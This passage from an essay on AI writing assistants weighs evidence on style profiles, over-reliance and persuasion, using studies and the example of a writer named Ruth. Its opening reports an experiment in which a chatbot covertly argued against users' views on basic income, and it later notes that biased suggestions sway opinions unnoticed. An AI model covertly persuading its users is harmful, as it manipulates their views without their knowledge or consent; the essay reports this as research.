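A single writing session can't show the effects of using an assistant every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a much longer experiment with a general chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, 3,160 people entered an eight-week trial. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

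Covert persuasion moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, and the true effect could be close to zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. The covert version had few chances to work because 40% of the people assigned to it never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt one.

In the same project, the researchers also paid participants to discuss the chosen subject, social media, with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, close to the shifts that Jakesch and colleagues found. A shift of 0.10 standard deviations was still detectable three weeks later.

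A writing assistant makes suggestions about whatever the user is writing, so it could influence their views on any subject. But most of Ruth's emails are about trains and meetings, where there is little to be persuaded of. The risk that suggestions will sway her is greatest on the few occasions when she writes to work out what she thinks.

The participants' familiarity with the chatbot didn't make it very persuasive. Some had given the chatbot a summary of their preferences from the AI they normally used. But Velez and colleagues didn't compare personalised and ordinary versions, and their chatbot wasn't writing on anyone's behalf. People may examine a chatbot's argument more carefully than a sentence about to go out under their own name.

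### What personalisation might add

Critics of style profiles think the profiles make all this worse, because Ruth will examine a suggestion less carefully when it sounds familiar, and so will accept some that she would have rejected in another style.

The evidence usually cited for this is that participants in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues accepted more AI text when they had a profile, by about 5 percentage points on average. But people would also accept more if the profile made the suggestions better. If Ruth's profile records that she never writes "I hope this finds you well," the tool will offer her fewer sentences she has good reason to refuse.

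A hypothetical example shows why the acceptance rate can't answer this question. Suppose each version of an assistant offers Ruth 100 suggestions, and we know which ones she would endorse on reflection.

| Version | Accepted, of those she would endorse | Accepted, of those she would not | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 30 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 36 |
| Profile that improves the suggestions | 45 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 49 |
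| Profile that lowers her guard | 34 of 40 | 15 of 60 | 49 |

Both profiles raise the number of suggestions she accepts from 36 to 49. One reduces the number she would regret accepting from 6 to 4, and the other raises it to 15. No published experiment on style profiles appears to have distinguished the two cases, although a study could do so by planting errors in drafts.

The interviews by Bhat and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, although their assistant had no style profile. Writers sometimes rejected a suggestion because of its voice. One thought a suggestion was "fine" but preferred to "articulate in my own way". A profile might have led that writer to accept it, but this would hardly count as over-reliance, since the writer had no objection to the content. Others rejected suggestions because they had no experience of what the sentence described, and they might have done so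 even if the suggestions had sounded like them.

The default style can also make people less critical of what the assistant writes. One participant thought its vocabulary and sentences made it sound like someone who had researched the subject, and said, "that's why I kinda started believing in it". In the 2023 experiment, most participants also thought the assistant was knowledgeable, and only 15% of those who disagreed with it thought otherwise. A suggestion in Ruth's style, with its short sentences and its "And", would sound much less like an expert. A profile might therefore remove one bad reason for trusting a sentence, that it sounds expert, but add another, that it sounds like the user's own writing.

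Jakesch and colleagues also found that people accepted more suggestions when the assistant shared their opinion, and that these people were less likely to notice its bias. They probably received suggestions that fit them better, and they probably examined those suggestions less. If style works as opinion did, critics and defenders could both be right about why Ruth accepts more suggestions.

### Where help does least harm

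Writers disagree about which kind of help is most intrusive. In *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, Reza and colleagues reviewed 109 papers on AI writing tools and interviewed 15 writers. They used a standard psychological model that divides writing into planning what to say, turning the plan into sentences, reviewing the result, and monitoring the process.

Writers who cared most about form, such as novelists, wanted control over the sentences and the reviewing, so they would probably accept help with planning more readily than help with wording. Writers who cared most about content, such as academics, wanted control over the planning. An assistant that drafts sentences in the user's style therefore does work that academics are more willing to hand over but that novelists most want to do themselves.

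There are exceptions even among creative writers. The review cites research in which some writers felt that getting ideas from an AI threatened their ownership and saw struggling with writer's block as part of being a writer.

These preferences don't show where the harm is. A novelist might happily accept ideas from an AI and be influenced by them without noticing. The opinion experiments suggest this can happen, since people took up the assistant's points even when they wrote the sentences themselves. An academic who plans her own argument and lets the tool word it has some protection, because she can compare the result with her plan. But she would need to check that the tool hasn't dropped qualifiers such as "perhaps".

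Timing probably matters as much as the kind of help. Bhat and colleagues interviewed writers who got a suggestion after a pause of a second or two, often before they had decided what to say. If Ruth writes her four bullet points first, she at least has a record of what she wanted to tell her friend. This fits the advice to offer help only when the writer asks for it.

Learners may also benefit from having to make decisions about the help they get. *Metacognitive Filtering and Cognitive Offloading in AI-Assisted L2 Writing*, a review of research on second-language writing, stresses that results depend on how much learners evaluate suggestions before using them. In *Is Gen AI an editor or a revision tool?*, some learners of English adopted suggestions selectively and began to see revision as a way to develop their meaning as well as correct mistakes. That study covered a single revision task,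 so it can't show whether the change lasted.

### When a tool lets people write more

Without AI, some people would write a much poorer text or none at all. People who argue against reliance usually assume that the writer could have managed well enough alone. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* cites research suggesting that less skilled writers gain the most from AI, because it helps them organise their material. If Ruth would otherwise have sent a shop-bought card, her friend gains the memories of the lake and the news of the visit. Ruth has then expressed more with the tool than she would have alone, even if she didn't choose most of the words.

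People writing in a second language have a similar reason to use these tools. *AI-associated academic writing anxiety in AI-assisted contexts* describes how AI lowers language barriers for Chinese postgraduates writing in English but also makes them worry about becoming dependent on it and losing the voice of their discipline. A style profile could help by counteracting the default style, which made Indian participants' essays more like Americans' in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

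A style profile may record the limits of a second-language writer's English as her style. She might write short, plain sentences only because she isn't yet confident with longer ones. A tool that learned from her English emails would reproduce those sentences, though she might prefer help sounding as she does in her first language. She could get closer to that by describing the voice she wants instead of supplying samples.

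The argument for personalisation is strongest for people who speak through a device. According to Weinberg and colleagues, they typically produce 12 to 18 words a minute, compared with 125 to 185 in ordinary speech. A 15-word reply that takes about six seconds to say aloud could take them a minute. By then the conversation may have moved on, and a joke may no longer be funny. Someone who accepts suggestions all day to join in may be using the tool heavily without over-relying on it.

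Speed also creates a risk, because correcting a suggestion requires the same slow typing as writing a sentence, and a user may instead accept something that isn't quite what she means. In earlier research that Weinberg and colleagues describe, some device users were willing to give up part of their authorship for speed when time was short. Others worried about authenticity, and still others feared that people would think them lazy for relying on AI. A model that predicts what a user would say should require fewer corrections, and so make this trade-off less severe.

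Weinberg, who has used such a device full-time for over a decade, trained his own model on seven months of recorded messages and then used its suggestions for three months. The model reflected his multicultural background in everyday conversation. But it sometimes suggested sharing intimate details with the wrong people, which could be a serious problem for someone who has to choose a suggestion quickly.

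Even before the profile produced any suggestions, it also affected what he said. He knew the app was recording him, so he avoided swearing and certain jokes. He then removed other expressions from the training data so that the model wouldn't produce them by itself. The resulting model was "well-behaved" and lacked much of his slang and dark humour.

This is one person's experience, and it is unusual because he designed the tool for himself and can type on a full keyboard. Someone who selects letters with her eyes would save more effort with a personalised model, but would also find its suggestions harder to correct. She may reasonably prefer a timely reply that sounds slightly too polite for her over the right words a minute late. Her device should still make it easy to type the right words when she would rather take the extra time.
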